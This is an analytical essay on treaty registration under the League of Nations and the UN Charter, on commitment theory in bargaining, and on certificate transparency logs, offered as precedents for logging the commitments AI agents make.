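# Treaty registration and public filing systems as precedents for logging AI agents' commitments

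## Hidden commitments, public registers and logs for AI agents

For well over a century, governments and international bodies have required parties to record certain promises in a register kept by someone else. States file treaties with the United Nations. Listed companies file important contracts with a securities regulator, lenders file notice of the property that secures their loans, and lobbyists file the names of the clients who pay them. Most of these duties are meant to prevent an agreement between two parties from misleading a third who does not know of it.

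The worry also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or organisation (the agent's principal), for example by negotiating, buying or agreeing to terms. Agents that bargain make promises to people and to other agents, and one proposed safeguard is to require agents to record these promises in a log. The older registers are the nearest thing to a test of that idea. To judge how well those registers worked, we need to know why people make binding promises and why they would hide them.

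### What a commitment does

A commitment is a promise or arrangement that limits what a party will do later, whether or not a court would enforce it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how giving up freedom of action can benefit a party, using the sale of a house as an example. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. Both would prefer many different prices to no sale, so neither has a conclusive reason to hold out for any particular one. The buyer then makes an irrevocable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

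The trick works only if the buyer cannot get out of the bet. The seller might offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third person would collect nothing. The seller must also know about the bet, or the buyer has restricted himself for no gain.

Agents can serve the same purpose as the bet. In Schelling's example, a buyer's agent has a board that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Once the seller learns this, the agent's lack of authority strengthens the buyer's bargaining position. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* makes the more general point that an agent with irreversible instructions is itself a commitment device. An AI agent whose instructions nobody can change in time would fit that description well.

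The house buyer commits himself against the seller. Other commitments benefit the other party, and these are promises in the ordinary sense. Schelling pointed to the legal "right" of a corporation to be sued. Although no company wants a lawsuit, one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to trust its promises.

Parties have every reason to disclose commitments of these kinds, so no law needs to require it. The difficulty is with hidden commitments, which the parties keep from people whose decisions would change if they knew. A common form is the side agreement, an unfiled promise that adds to or alters a filed one. Some motives for secrecy are respectable. Schelling noted that two sides who both fear deadlock may agree to keep their talks private because a public position is hard to retreat from. Other motives are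 less respectable, as when a payment between two competitors would be evidence of illegal collusion.

### A secret rebate in numbers

Suppose a seller's agent promises buyer B that none of B's competitors pays less than 10 a unit, and B orders 1,000 units on that basis. The agent then approaches C, a competitor of B that will buy 1,000 units at 8 but none at 10. It invoices C at 10 and secretly agrees to a rebate of 2 a unit, or 2,000 in total. Each unit costs the seller 5 to make.

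| | Profit on B's order | Profit on C's order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Secret rebate to C | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| B learns of the rebate and gets the same price | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The seller gains 2,000 from secrecy, which is the amount B overpays under the terms of the promise. B's real loss may be larger. If both buyers resell the goods, C can charge 9.50 and still make 1.50 a unit, while B would lose 0.50 a unit at that price. B may also have stopped looking for other suppliers because of the promise. American railroads gave favoured shippers similar rebates in the nineteenth century.

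Disclosure would not necessarily have got B the lower price. If the unit cost is 7 instead of 5, the three totals become 3,000, 4,000 and 2,000, and a seller who had to reveal the rebate would prefer to lose C's order. A filing duty can therefore succeed by preventing the deal, in which case nothing is filed and C's customers go without the cheaper goods.

Secrecy can also hurt the seller. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, analysed a single manufacturer that supplies two identical retailers. To illustrate their argument with hypothetical numbers, suppose the retail price is 16 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 4 to produce. The most profitable plan is to sell 6 units at a price of 10, which yields a profit of 36. Each retailer pays the manufacturer 30 for 3 units. But once one retailer has signed, the manufacturer and the other retailer do best by secretly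 agreeing on 4.5 units. The retail price then falls to 8.50, and the retailer that paid 30 for its 3 units receives only 25.50 for them.

A retailer who can follow this reasoning will refuse the original terms. In the equilibrium that Rey and Tirole consider most plausible, each retailer expects the manufacturer to make the best private deal it can with the other. Each retailer buys 4 units, the price is 8 and the manufacturer earns 32, which is 4 less than under the original plan, because it cannot show that it has made no secret deal. If each retailer instead assumed that the other always received the same offer, the more profitable plan would hold.

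Shoppers, meanwhile, pay 8 instead of 10. *Vertical relations, opportunism, and welfare* confirms that in this setting secret dealing brings retail prices below the monopoly level. A public register of supply contracts might restore the manufacturer's monopoly power. That is a real objection to registers in some markets, so anyone arguing for one has to explain whom the secrecy misleads and what they lose.

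B did try to protect itself by asking for a promise about rivals' prices. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, studied clauses of this kind, which bar a supplier from discriminating between its buyers, and found that they generally fail to stop the supplier from favouring one buyer at another's expense. They suggested that this may be why suppliers so often use cruder assurances, such as exclusive dealing or uniform franchise contracts that hardly change.

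### When the other side cannot see the commitment

Schelling's house buyer needed the seller to be able to see his bet. Later economists asked how much of a commitment's value remains when the other side sees it imperfectly or not at all.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, took the case of a contract between a principal and its agent that the opponent cannot read. Can such a contract commit the agent? In the basic case Katz's answer was no, and the reasoning is short. The opponent cannot react to terms it cannot see, so its behaviour stays the same if the principal rewrites them. The principal will therefore choose whatever terms do best against that behaviour, and the agent ends up doing what the principal would have done in person. The possible outcomes are the same with the agent as without. (An outcome here means a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing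 course alone.)

Katz made this conditional on its being common knowledge that some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, such as motivating effort and sharing risk. Katz expected that condition to fail in most real cases. When it fails, the terms a principal writes to solve those problems may commit the agent as a side effect.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer can make a mean offer, which gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, or a generous offer, which does the reverse. Both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder acting alone accepts the mean offer, since 1 is better than 0. But if the responder hires an agent who is paid only for refusing mean offers or accepting generous ones, a proposer who can read that contract makes the generous offer.

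The proposer may see that the responder has hired an agent, but not on what terms. One possible outcome is that the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume a soft contract and make the low offer anyway. Koçkesen and Ok thought this assumption unreasonable, because nobody would pay an agent to collect the 1 they could have had for free. A sensible proposer who meets an agent should therefore infer that its instructions are tough. The argument requires that the agent cost less than the 4 at stake and that principal and agent do not secretly renegotiate once play has begun. The second condition looks hard to meet for an AI agent, whose principal may be able to change its instructions in seconds.

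Hidden instructions are not always bad for the other side. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that in games where both players can sign hidden contracts with agents, they can sustain outcomes that leave both better off than without agents.

In the cases so far, the commitment is either visible or invisible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied a commitment that is almost perfectly visible and found that even the slightest noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces Bagwell's example with the following payoffs, with the leader's listed first.

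| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two players move at once, the leader plays C, which gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also C, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader does better with S, because the follower's best reply is S and the leader gets 5. Now suppose that the follower sees the move correctly 99 times in 100. A follower who was sure the leader would play S would treat any sighting of C as an error and still play S, so the leader could switch to C and get 6. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is therefore the one where each gets 4.

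van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that everything hangs on the word "predictably". Let the leader play S 99% of the time and C the remaining 1%. A sighting of C is now as likely to be genuine as mistaken, so the follower has reason to take it seriously and responds to it with C about half the time. That is enough to deter the leader from playing C more often. The leader earns 4.99 on average, almost the full value of commitment. In Turocy's calculations an equilibrium of this sort exists as long as the signal is right at least three times in four.

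Another equilibrium exists in which the leader hardly ever plays S, so the question is which one real players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theoretical argument for the one close to full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with many players, too, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise, except for unusual combinations of payoffs. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment with four versions of a Bagwell-type game, each with a different signal quality, in which experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. On balance, a little noise probably does not eliminate the value of commitment.

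The cost of observing a commitment may matter more. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's move reduces payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe it. A follower who is confident of what the leader has done will not bother to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to the plan. Commitment regains its value, however, when players are less than fully rational, and Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that preserves that value fully in contests where the second mover can observe more precisely at a cost. The fragility result is still a useful warning for the design of registers, since a filing that is legally public but tedious to find may do little for the people it was meant to inform.

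### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added, built so that readers can detect later changes. Its established use is for website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. A careless or corrupt authority can issue one to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies logs that let the bank find out.

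An authority submits a certificate, and the log's operator returns a signed, dated receipt and adds the certificate to the list in order. The operator then computes a hash of each entry, which is a short string of fixed length that changes if even one letter of the entry changes. The operator joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the digest. The digest depends on every entry and on their order, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes it as a snapshot of all the records. Anyone who wrote down the digest in March can recalculate it from the same entries in June, and a mismatch means somebody has tampered with them.

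Readers can check the log without downloading all of it. To prove that the log contains a given entry, the operator supplies the hashes a reader needs to rebuild the digest from that entry, about twenty for a log of a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. However, a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different readers. Laurie and colleagues leave the remedy outside their specification and say that readers must trust the operator to that extent.

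All of these proofs concern entries that somebody submitted, so they cannot show what the parties left out. B could read every entry in a log of sales agreements and establish that it contains no rebate to C, but B would find the same thing if the seller had granted a rebate and not logged it. The proofs also do not establish that an entry is accurate or complete. If the seller logs C's contract at 10 a unit and leaves out the side agreement, the log will preserve the misleading entry unchanged.

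Web certificates can avoid the problem of omission because browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without a log's receipt. A certificate is useful only when a site presents it to a browser, so an unlogged one would then be nearly useless, and Laurie and colleagues expect this to motivate people to log them. The secret rebate can't be checked this way, because C needs only the money from the seller, and nobody who might ask for a receipt sees the payment. A log of AI agents' commitments would face this difficulty wherever two agents can carry out a deal without a third party's help.

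### When a party files

Whether a party will file can be written as a simple condition. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how people behave. A party files when

D < pF + E

where D is the cost of disclosure, p the chance that somebody detects an unfiled commitment, F the penalty in that event, and E the value that the party loses because an unfiled commitment is harder to enforce.

In the rebate example, D is 2,000, the price cut that the seller would owe B. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is 10,000, pF is 1,000. If C also asks for another 500 because it is unsure of being able to claim an unfiled rebate in court, E is 500. Then pF + E is 1,500, which is less than D, so the seller keeps the rebate hidden. If the chance of detection doubles, pF + E rises to 2,500, and the seller files the rebate or, if the deal is not worth doing in the open, drops it.

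If the seller and C have dealt with each other for years, C does not need a court, because a seller who cheated would lose C's future orders. E falls to nearly nothing, and even with the higher chance of detection pF + E is only 2,000, which leaves the seller indifferent. Schelling observed that many agreements hold because future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating today, and that parties can build up such trust by starting with small bargains. A rule that strips unfiled commitments of legal force works only through E, so it will affect strangers most and may hardly affect old partners, who are also the people best placed to keep a secret. Two AI agents that trade with each other thousands of times a day could become old partners in this sense within a week.

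D can also be negative. Schelling's house buyer wants the seller to know about the bet and would file it without the threat of punishment. A register therefore tends to fill up first with commitments that nobody wished to hide, so its size is poor evidence that it has exposed hidden ones. A better measure is the compliance rate, the share of required filings that parties make completely and on time. This rate is hard to calculate because nobody has a full count of unfiled commitments.

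This raises five questions about a register. The first is coverage, or which kinds of commitment must be filed. The second is timing, because a filing that appears after B has placed its order is of little use to B. The third is the sanction for not filing, which may be loss of legal force, loss of priority over other claimants, a fine or refusal of access. The fourth is who checks, and it matters whether that is an official with powers of inspection, a rival with a grievance or no one in particular. The fifth is displacement, in which hidden dealing moves into forms that the filing duty does not cover. For example, if the rule covers rebates, the seller can invoice C at the full 10 and pay C 2,000 for "advertising".

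## League of Nations: no treaty binding until registered

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, opened the first general register of treaties in June 1920. Its founding charter, the Covenant, required governments to register their treaties and made unregistered treaties non-binding. Governments filed nearly 5,000 treaties, but several kept their most sensitive military promises out of the register. No court or League body is known to have applied the penalty to a secret treaty.

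### The wartime treaties and Wilson's rule

Secret alliances were common before the First World War. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, found that over 80% of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or wholly secret. During the war the Allies also made secret promises about territory. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia reached an understanding over Constantinople and signed the Treaty of London with Italy, which then changed sides and declared war on Austria-Hungary.

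The Bolsheviks found the texts of secret treaties in the Russian foreign ministry when they took power in November 1917. Trotsky (1917), in *Publication of the Secret Treaties*, called secret diplomacy the weapon of a propertied minority "compelled to deceive the majority", and Soviet newspapers began to print the texts. The Spectator (1917), not yet sure the texts were authentic, listed a plan to divide much of Asiatic Turkey among Russia, Britain and France, and Russia's consent to a buffer state on the left bank of the Rhine in return for a free hand in Poland.

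The first of US President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, in January 1918, called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Hudson (1925), in *The Registration and Publication of Treaties*, noted that Wilson may have written those words without knowing what the secret treaties contained. Wilson later told Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, that he accepted private discussions but not secret agreements.

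Earlier reformers had asked for much less. A conference at Bern in 1894 discussed a joint office for publishing treaties, without result. According to Geck's *Die Registrierung und Veröffentlichung völkerrechtlicher Verträge* (1962), the people behind such plans mainly wanted an overview of treaty law and considered neither a ban on secret treaties nor a serious penalty.

Lansing and Alfred Zimmern of the British Foreign Office both proposed registering treaties with the League's Secretariat, and David Hunter Miller, a legal adviser to the American delegation, contributed the requirement of publicity. The draft that reached the commission on the League in February 1919 provided for both but had no real penalty. On 10 February Wilson proposed adding that no treaty should take effect until it was registered.

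The commission accepted this rule with hardly any resistance, although it overturned existing treaty law. According to Geck, the governments most attached to secret diplomacy went along because they were bargaining with Wilson over peace terms that mattered more to them, and because public opinion was on his side. The rule also required no immediate sacrifice from them, because the commission limited it to future treaties.

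Article 18 of the League's Covenant required members to register every later "treaty or international engagement" immediately with the Secretariat, which had to publish it as soon as possible. The article ends: "No such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered."

The League of Nations' *Treaty Series* (1920) reproduces the working rules that the League's Council approved in May 1920. The Secretariat read the duty to register broadly, to cover any act by which governments meant to create legal obligations between themselves. A party was supposed to send a complete copy with all declarations and protocols, and a statement that this was the full agreement. Either party could file alone, and by telegram if necessary. The first nine filings dealt with subjects such as Scandinavian coinage, air traffic with Switzerland and telegraphs between Belgium and the Netherlands.

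### The Franco-Belgian accord of 1920

A harder case arose within three months, when France and Belgium concluded a military accord on 7 September 1920. Its existence was public knowledge. Days earlier, the Auckland Star (1920) had carried reports that the two countries would support each other against an attack from the east, with a definite role for Antwerp and a fixed direction of retreat for the Belgians. The governments exchanged letters approving the accord on 10 and 15 September. The League of Nations' *Section files* show that the Secretariat registered the letters as number 56, but the governments never sent it the accord itself. Readers of the register could learn that a military agreement existed, but not when either army would have to fight or what it would have to do.

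*The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017) uses archival records to trace how League officials handled this. Eric Drummond, the Secretary-General, concluded that the Secretariat had to assume the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant and "rely on the pledged word of France and Belgium". Dionisio Anzilotti, an Italian jurist on the staff, thought that an unregistered agreement imposed a "moral" obligation if the parties accepted it as binding. Drummond considered such a treaty entirely outside the League's concern. In his view, no one could base an appeal to the League on it, and it bound the parties only as long as both felt bound.

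Both men believed that states had no unconditional duty to register, which is hard to reconcile with the word "every" in Article 18. Their reading suited a new organisation that could not inspect governments' files. It also allowed a government to keep an agreement secret if it could do without the League's help in enforcing it, which Wilson had not intended.

In February 1921 Arthur Balfour, Britain's representative on the Council, said openly that the accord had a "secret and purely technical chapter". He argued that, in the interests of peace, it could not be registered or published.

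### The jurists' committee and the failed amendment

The Council then asked a committee of jurists what Article 18 meant in law. Although Balfour acknowledged that the Franco-Belgian treaty had made the inquiry necessary, two of the committee's five seats went to the legal advisers of the French and Belgian foreign ministries. The two governments whose filing was in question therefore helped interpret the rule. The Secretariat told the committee that the number of filings was unsatisfactory and that full registration was unlikely. Many agreements were trivial, and governments wanted to hide some of the important ones.

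The committee held that the duty covered every agreement that could create obligations under international law, whatever its form or importance. It also held that an unregistered treaty exists and neither party may abandon it, but its performance is suspended until somebody registers it. Until then, neither party can require the other to carry it out, and neither can rely on it against third states or the League. The members could not agree on whether registration applied retroactively from the date of the treaty.

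Suppose that A secretly promises to send B ten divisions if C attacks. On the committee's reading, A cannot back out of the promise, but B cannot demand the troops until the treaty is registered. This sanction burdens the parties very little because they can lift it whenever they like. B can keep the treaty secret for years and telegraph it to the Secretariat on the day C crosses the border. The promise then becomes fully binding, and C learns of it too late to be deterred by it or to prepare for it.

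The committee also thought the rule too radical and suggested two changes. The first would exempt technical and administrative agreements, by which the jurists meant mainly financial arrangements and the military details of defensive treaties. Under the second, unregistered treaties would still be binding, but parties could not invoke them before League bodies. The drafters of the United Nations Charter chose a similar restriction in 1945.

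A committee of the League's Assembly, where every member state had a seat, went less far. It proposed to keep the sanction but let a filing within three months take effect from the date of the treaty, and to exempt purely technical instruments with no bearing on political relations and those that merely put a registered treaty into effect. Geck thought these exemptions, though not aimed at political treaties, would have made evasion easier. Governments that already described a secret military accord as technical would surely have tried to use them.

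The jurists' proposals met loud opposition, and the *Manchester Guardian* ran them under the headline "A Threat to the League". Lord Robert Cecil, a delegate for South Africa, agreed that minor agreements needed an exemption but disliked the one proposed. He suggested that the president of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the time, decide in confidence which treaties qualified. That idea also failed after the committee's spokesman raised legal and political difficulties. The Assembly postponed the question in October 1921 and again in 1922, and never took it up again, so the text of Article 18 remained as broad and severe as before.

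### What the registrations count

Hudson (1928), in *Registration of Treaties of the United States*, obtained the number of filings from the Secretariat.

| 1920 (from June) | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 | 1924 | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 128 | 165 | 180 | 251 | 249 | 350 | 221 |

Filings rose from 128 in 1921 to 350 in 1926, which shows that filing became a habit. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many treaties members had made. Donaldson points out that the register lacked even some treaties that governments published at home. Between 1920 and 1930 the British Empire filed the most and France considerably fewer, while China and Siam filed thirteen each and Persia four. A low number could mean that a country made few treaties, that its partners did the filing, or that it neglected its duty to file.

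The counts are also weak evidence of whether governments filed on time. Governments registered 41 treaties in January 1922 and three in February, which looks more like clearing a backlog than filing "forthwith". The last entry in the register, number 4,834, was a 1934 agreement that reached the Secretariat in October 1944.

Official assurances are no better as evidence. In 1927 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that he was "not aware" of any unregistered treaty between League members since 1919, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. In January of that year, one of his officials had looked at an unregistered agreement with Uruguay about requisitioned ships, which the Treasury insisted was an executive arrangement and not a treaty. The official found this awkward and wrote that "there must be a considerable number of such agreements that we have not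 registered". Chamberlain may have answered honestly, since he might not have known about agreements that departments did not call treaties.

### How secrecy survived

Governments seldom hid a whole alliance; more often they hid only part of it, in a military annex. In February 1921, France and Poland made their political agreement public but kept their military convention secret. Only military delegates had signed the convention, so it could pass as a purely military matter. Donaldson quotes an admission in a French note of January 1922 that the convention contained political articles, because they settled when the two countries had to act together.

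Both governments acted as if they were still bound despite the missing registration. French officials wanted the clauses carried out "strictly and without delay", and the Poles complained that France was late with military credits it had promised without reservation. Even the text they disclosed left out an article that made the agreement's entry into force depend on commercial accords still under negotiation. It was omitted because Polish critics might have taken it as proof that France cared mainly about its economic interests.

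In 1930 a member of the British Parliament asked whether treaties had to be published in full to be valid, citing the Belgian and Polish agreements and a Czech-Romanian alliance. According to Hansard (1930), the government replied that a secret engagement attached to a registered treaty could not be binding if either party disputed its validity. The sanction therefore applied only if one of the two governments that had agreed to the secret challenged it.

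Another method was to deny that an understanding was a legal commitment. In 1927 Britain and Italy put in writing an understanding about the Arabian side of the Red Sea. One Foreign Office official thought it had "the appearance of being an international engagement". Others called it a "gentlemen's agreement", meaning it was not legally binding, and it stayed secret. Ten years later Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, described British policy on that coast to Parliament, but the government still concealed that written terms existed. Arthur Ponsonby, a junior minister, had promised in 1924 that the government would tell Parliament even about understandings without a signed document, but Donaldson found that officials largely forgot this promise.

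The best-known secret texts date from August 1939. Britain and Poland published an agreement in which each promised to help the other against aggression by a "European power". A secret protocol, which they treated as an integral part of the agreement, specified that this meant Germany. Readers of the public text could have believed Britain had also promised to defend Poland against the Soviet Union. The British government released the protocol only in 1945.

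In the same week Germany and the Soviet Union published a treaty of non-aggression and kept secret a protocol that divided Poland and the Baltic states into spheres of influence. Germany had left the League by then, but the Soviet Union was still a member, so Article 18 applied to the protocol and made it non-binding. That did not protect Poland, which both signatories invaded within weeks. In each case the side agreement changed what the public treaty meant for a country that relied on it or had reason to fear it.

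Half-disclosure also hurt the allies. In 1929 a Dutch newspaper printed what it claimed were the secret Franco-Belgian terms, along with a supposed British proposal to march through the neutral Netherlands. The Spectator's *The Alleged Secret Treaty* (1929) described the alarm among journalists and the public in the Netherlands and Germany. The governments called the document a forgery, but readers could not check this because the governments had kept the real accord out of the register.

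### Unregistered treaties in court

Hudson (1934), in *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice*, searched for disputes in which anyone had relied on the sanction and found two. One began in 1928 before a commission that was hearing French claims against Mexico. The commission had existed for three years when Mexico's representative argued that the convention it was based on was not binding, because France had not shown that the convention was registered. France registered it a few weeks later, almost four years after signing it. The commission's president, unaware of this, upheld the convention. The president thought the sanction applied in full between League members, but Mexico was not a member at the time and the commission was independent of the League.

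The other dispute followed a coup in El Salvador in 1931. A Central American treaty of 1923 barred its members from recognising governments that took power by coup, and the neighbouring states were slow to deal with the new president. In August 1933 the Salvadoran parliament unanimously declared the treaty non-existent for want of registration. The treaty had been public for ten years, and El Salvador had already given notice of withdrawal. In both disputes the party that cited Article 18 wanted to escape a well-known treaty, and nobody had been deceived.

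The Permanent Court did not apply the sanction either. In August 1924 it took jurisdiction over a Greek claim against Britain partly on the basis of a protocol registered six days after the judgment. In 1925 it relied heavily on a 1921 agreement between Poland and the Free City of Danzig that was not registered until 1931. Both texts had a party outside the League, and the League's Council had known of the Danzig agreement since 1922. But the Court also heard several cases between League members under special agreements to litigate that the parties had not registered. Philip Jessup, an American lawyer who worked on the United Nations Charter in 1945, could find no satisfactory explanation for the Court's silence about Article 18.

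### What publicity achieved

The register achieved much of what its supporters wanted. By the start of 1934 it held 3,312 registrations, and the League had published nearly all of them, with French and English translations where needed. In *Registration of United States Treaties at Geneva*, Hudson (1934) called compliance "general and almost universal". Hudson had campaigned for the register and was not neutral, but he also admitted that nobody could be certain it contained every treaty.

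The United States never joined the League, but from 1926 it sent the Secretariat copies of its published treaties. If the other party was a member, the Secretariat asked whether it wished to register the treaty. Most did, sometimes after a long delay. The American copies thus unintentionally revealed treaties that members had failed to file. In 1934 the United States agreed to register its treaties itself. A party could also register a treaty alone, even against its partner's wishes. *The Registration of Treaties* (Hudson, 1930) notes that Britain protested when the Irish Free State registered their 1921 treaty.

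Inside governments, lawyers and clerks often argued for filing. Eric Beckett, a Foreign Office legal adviser, wrote in 1933 that the test for registration was whether an agreement was meant to create binding legal obligations, whatever its form. But lawyers also made secrecy easier. Deeks, in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, drew on Donaldson's history to show that lawyers first pressed governments to register and, when ministers refused, tried to reduce the breach by reading the duty narrowly, moving sensitive parts into annexes, or leaving it unclear whether a text was binding. Their concern for legality probably led governments to file more treaties, but also to publish more treaties with parts left out.

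Ethiopia gained more from publicity than any state gained from the rule that unregistered treaties were not binding. In December 1925 Britain and Italy exchanged notes promising to support each other's plans for concessions on Ethiopian territory. They did not consult Ethiopia, a League member, which protested to the League in 1926. The League published the correspondence, members of Parliament questioned the British government, and both powers declared that they did not intend to coerce Ethiopia. Ethiopia might have argued that the notes violated the Covenant's ban on engagements inconsistent with its terms, but it could embarrass Britain and Italy without a legal ruling. To do so, it had to know about the notes, whereas Poland did not know about the German-Soviet protocol in August 1939.

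It is uncertain whether the register made secret alliances rarer. They were uncommon after 1916, but Kuo found them just as uncommon before 1870, when there was no register. Kuo attributes the wave in between to earlier secret alliances, which put states under pressure to keep later pacts secret too, so that no secret ally would feel ranked below a public one.

### Why nobody applied the sanction

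One explanation is that lawyers never agreed on what Article 18 meant. Some thought an unregistered treaty was void, others that it was only suspended, and others, like Drummond, that it was no business of the League's. But a court could have chosen among these readings, as courts do with any unclear rule. Even on the jurists' fairly mild view, the Permanent Court should not have enforced an unregistered treaty between members, yet it did so without comment.

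The rule's severity explains the Court's conduct better. The rule treated a secret alliance and a late filing about the post in Danzig the same way. If the Court had applied it strictly, it would have rejected texts that everybody knew about and turned away governments that had come to it by consent, without helping any deceived third party. A smaller penalty for lateness would have been easier to impose. The governments that wanted to narrow the rule in 1921 had a reasonable objection, even if some of them also had something to hide.

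Secret alliances never reached a judge, so the severity of the penalty can hardly explain why they escaped it. Somebody had to invoke Article 18 before a judge, and nobody was well placed to do so. An ally that wanted the promise kept would not question it, and one that wanted to escape would have had to reveal its own part in the concealment. The alliance's target usually did not have the text, and a ruling that its enemies were not legally bound to fight would not have stopped them from fighting. The Secretariat had no power to inspect files and struggled even to pay for proofreading and printing.

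In terms of the filing condition given earlier (D < pF + E), Article 18 imposed no separate penalty F. It relied entirely on E, the loss of legal enforcement, which mattered little to military allies. France and Poland each needed the other against Germany, so they expected each other to perform, and neither planned to sue. Deeks's *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* summarises a similar argument by the lawyer Danae Azaria that states still make secret treaties because they trust means of enforcement outside central institutions. States could also file late, which reduced E further. In 1928, France registered its convention with Mexico only after Mexico had objected.

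## United Nations: unregistered treaties cannot be invoked

The United Nations kept the League's idea of a general treaty register but set a weaker penalty for failing to register. Article 102 of the UN Charter of 1945 requires members to register "every treaty and every international agreement" with the Secretariat as soon as possible, and the Secretariat to publish them. An unregistered treaty is still binding, but its parties may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the Security Council, the General Assembly and the International Court of Justice. By 2020 the register held more than 73,000 treaties. Many others in force are missing, and the known gaps seem to result more from neglect than concealment.

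### A milder sanction

The Charter's rule closely resembles one that the League's committee of jurists suggested in 1921. The Charter's drafters probably preferred it because it left well-known but unregistered treaties in force, whereas the League's rule had cast doubt on them.

Lillich (1971), in *The Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations*, thought this a mild response to what is arguably a breach of the Charter. In theory the United Nations could expel a member that persistently failed to register its treaties, but Lillich noted that nobody had seriously considered expulsion, because it would be grossly disproportionate to the offence.

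In the earlier example, A secretly promises B ten divisions if C attacks. On the League jurists' reading, B could not demand the troops until somebody registered the treaty. Under the Charter, A owes them as soon as the treaty is in force. If A refuses, B cannot rely on the treaty in the Security Council or the International Court. B can still take A to an arbitral tribunal if A has agreed to arbitration, because such a tribunal is not a UN organ. B can also retaliate by suspending one of its own promises to A, which international lawyers call a countermeasure, even if both promises are secret. Arbitration may reveal the treaty, so it suits B only if B cares more about the troops than about secrecy.

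The ban applies only to the parties, so Article 102 does not prevent C from showing a leaked copy of the treaty to the Security Council. But C has to find the treaty first, and the rule gives little help with that.

Article 102 also sets no fixed deadline, so a party can still wait for a dispute before filing, as it could under the League. The Charter imposes no fine (F in the filing condition), and the loss of enforceability (E) is smaller than under the League and easy to reverse.

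Even the meaning of "invoke" is unsettled. The rule might only stop a party from using an unregistered treaty to bring a case before the Court. It might also stop a party from claiming that the other side has broken the treaty, or even from using the treaty to interpret a registered one. The issue arose in a case that India brought in 2017 over Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom Pakistan had sentenced to death for spying. Pakistan relied on a 2008 agreement with India on consular access to prisoners, and India objected that the agreement was unregistered. In 2019 the Court rejected Pakistan's argument because it found that the agreement did not displace India's rights under an older convention. As in the disputes of the League period, the government that complained of non-registration was a party to the agreement and so had always known about it.

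### From signature to publication

The General Assembly adopted the current regulations in the United Nations' *Strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework* (2021). They allow filing only once a treaty is in force, or being applied provisionally, between at least two parties. Outsiders can therefore learn of a commitment from the register only after it binds the parties.

Any party may file, and one filing fulfils the duty for all of them. If a treaty has a depositary, meaning a government or organisation that keeps the original, the regulations encourage the depositary to file it. The filer sends a certified copy in every language the treaty was concluded in, with all annexes that are an integral part of it. In an accompanying statement, the filer certifies that the copy is true and complete, and gives when and where the treaty was concluded and when and how it entered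 into force. Most filers now submit these documents electronically.

The Secretariat's Treaty Section then checks whether the document is a written agreement under international law between parties able to make one. According to a United Nations survey of practice in the late 1990s, the Secretariat declined to register an agreement between the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development and the Brazilian state of Bahia, because a state within a federation does not usually have the power to make treaties.

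The UN Secretariat's staff do not rule on whether the parties meant to be bound. According to the *Note by the Secretariat*, registration implies no judgement about the nature of a document and cannot make it a treaty if it was not already one. The Secretariat has even registered declarations by a single state.

The Secretariat gives each treaty that passes the check a number and uses the day it received the treaty as the date of registration. It issues a public certificate and puts the original text online. Later it prints the treaty in the United Nations Treaty Series, with translations into English and French.

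### The pending file

The Treaty Section also looks for missing agreements. According to the United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020), when a new treaty refers to an unregistered agreement, the Secretariat asks for that agreement. It registers the new treaty unless the missing agreement is essential to applying it, in which case the treaty goes into a "pending" file. The United Nations' *Checklist for Registration* tells governments to look for such references before they file.

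This improves on the League's practice. Today's Secretariat would probably hold back the letters that France and Belgium filed without their military accord. But its staff can ask only for agreements that the filed text mentions, so they would still register a public treaty that doesn't mention its secret protocol.

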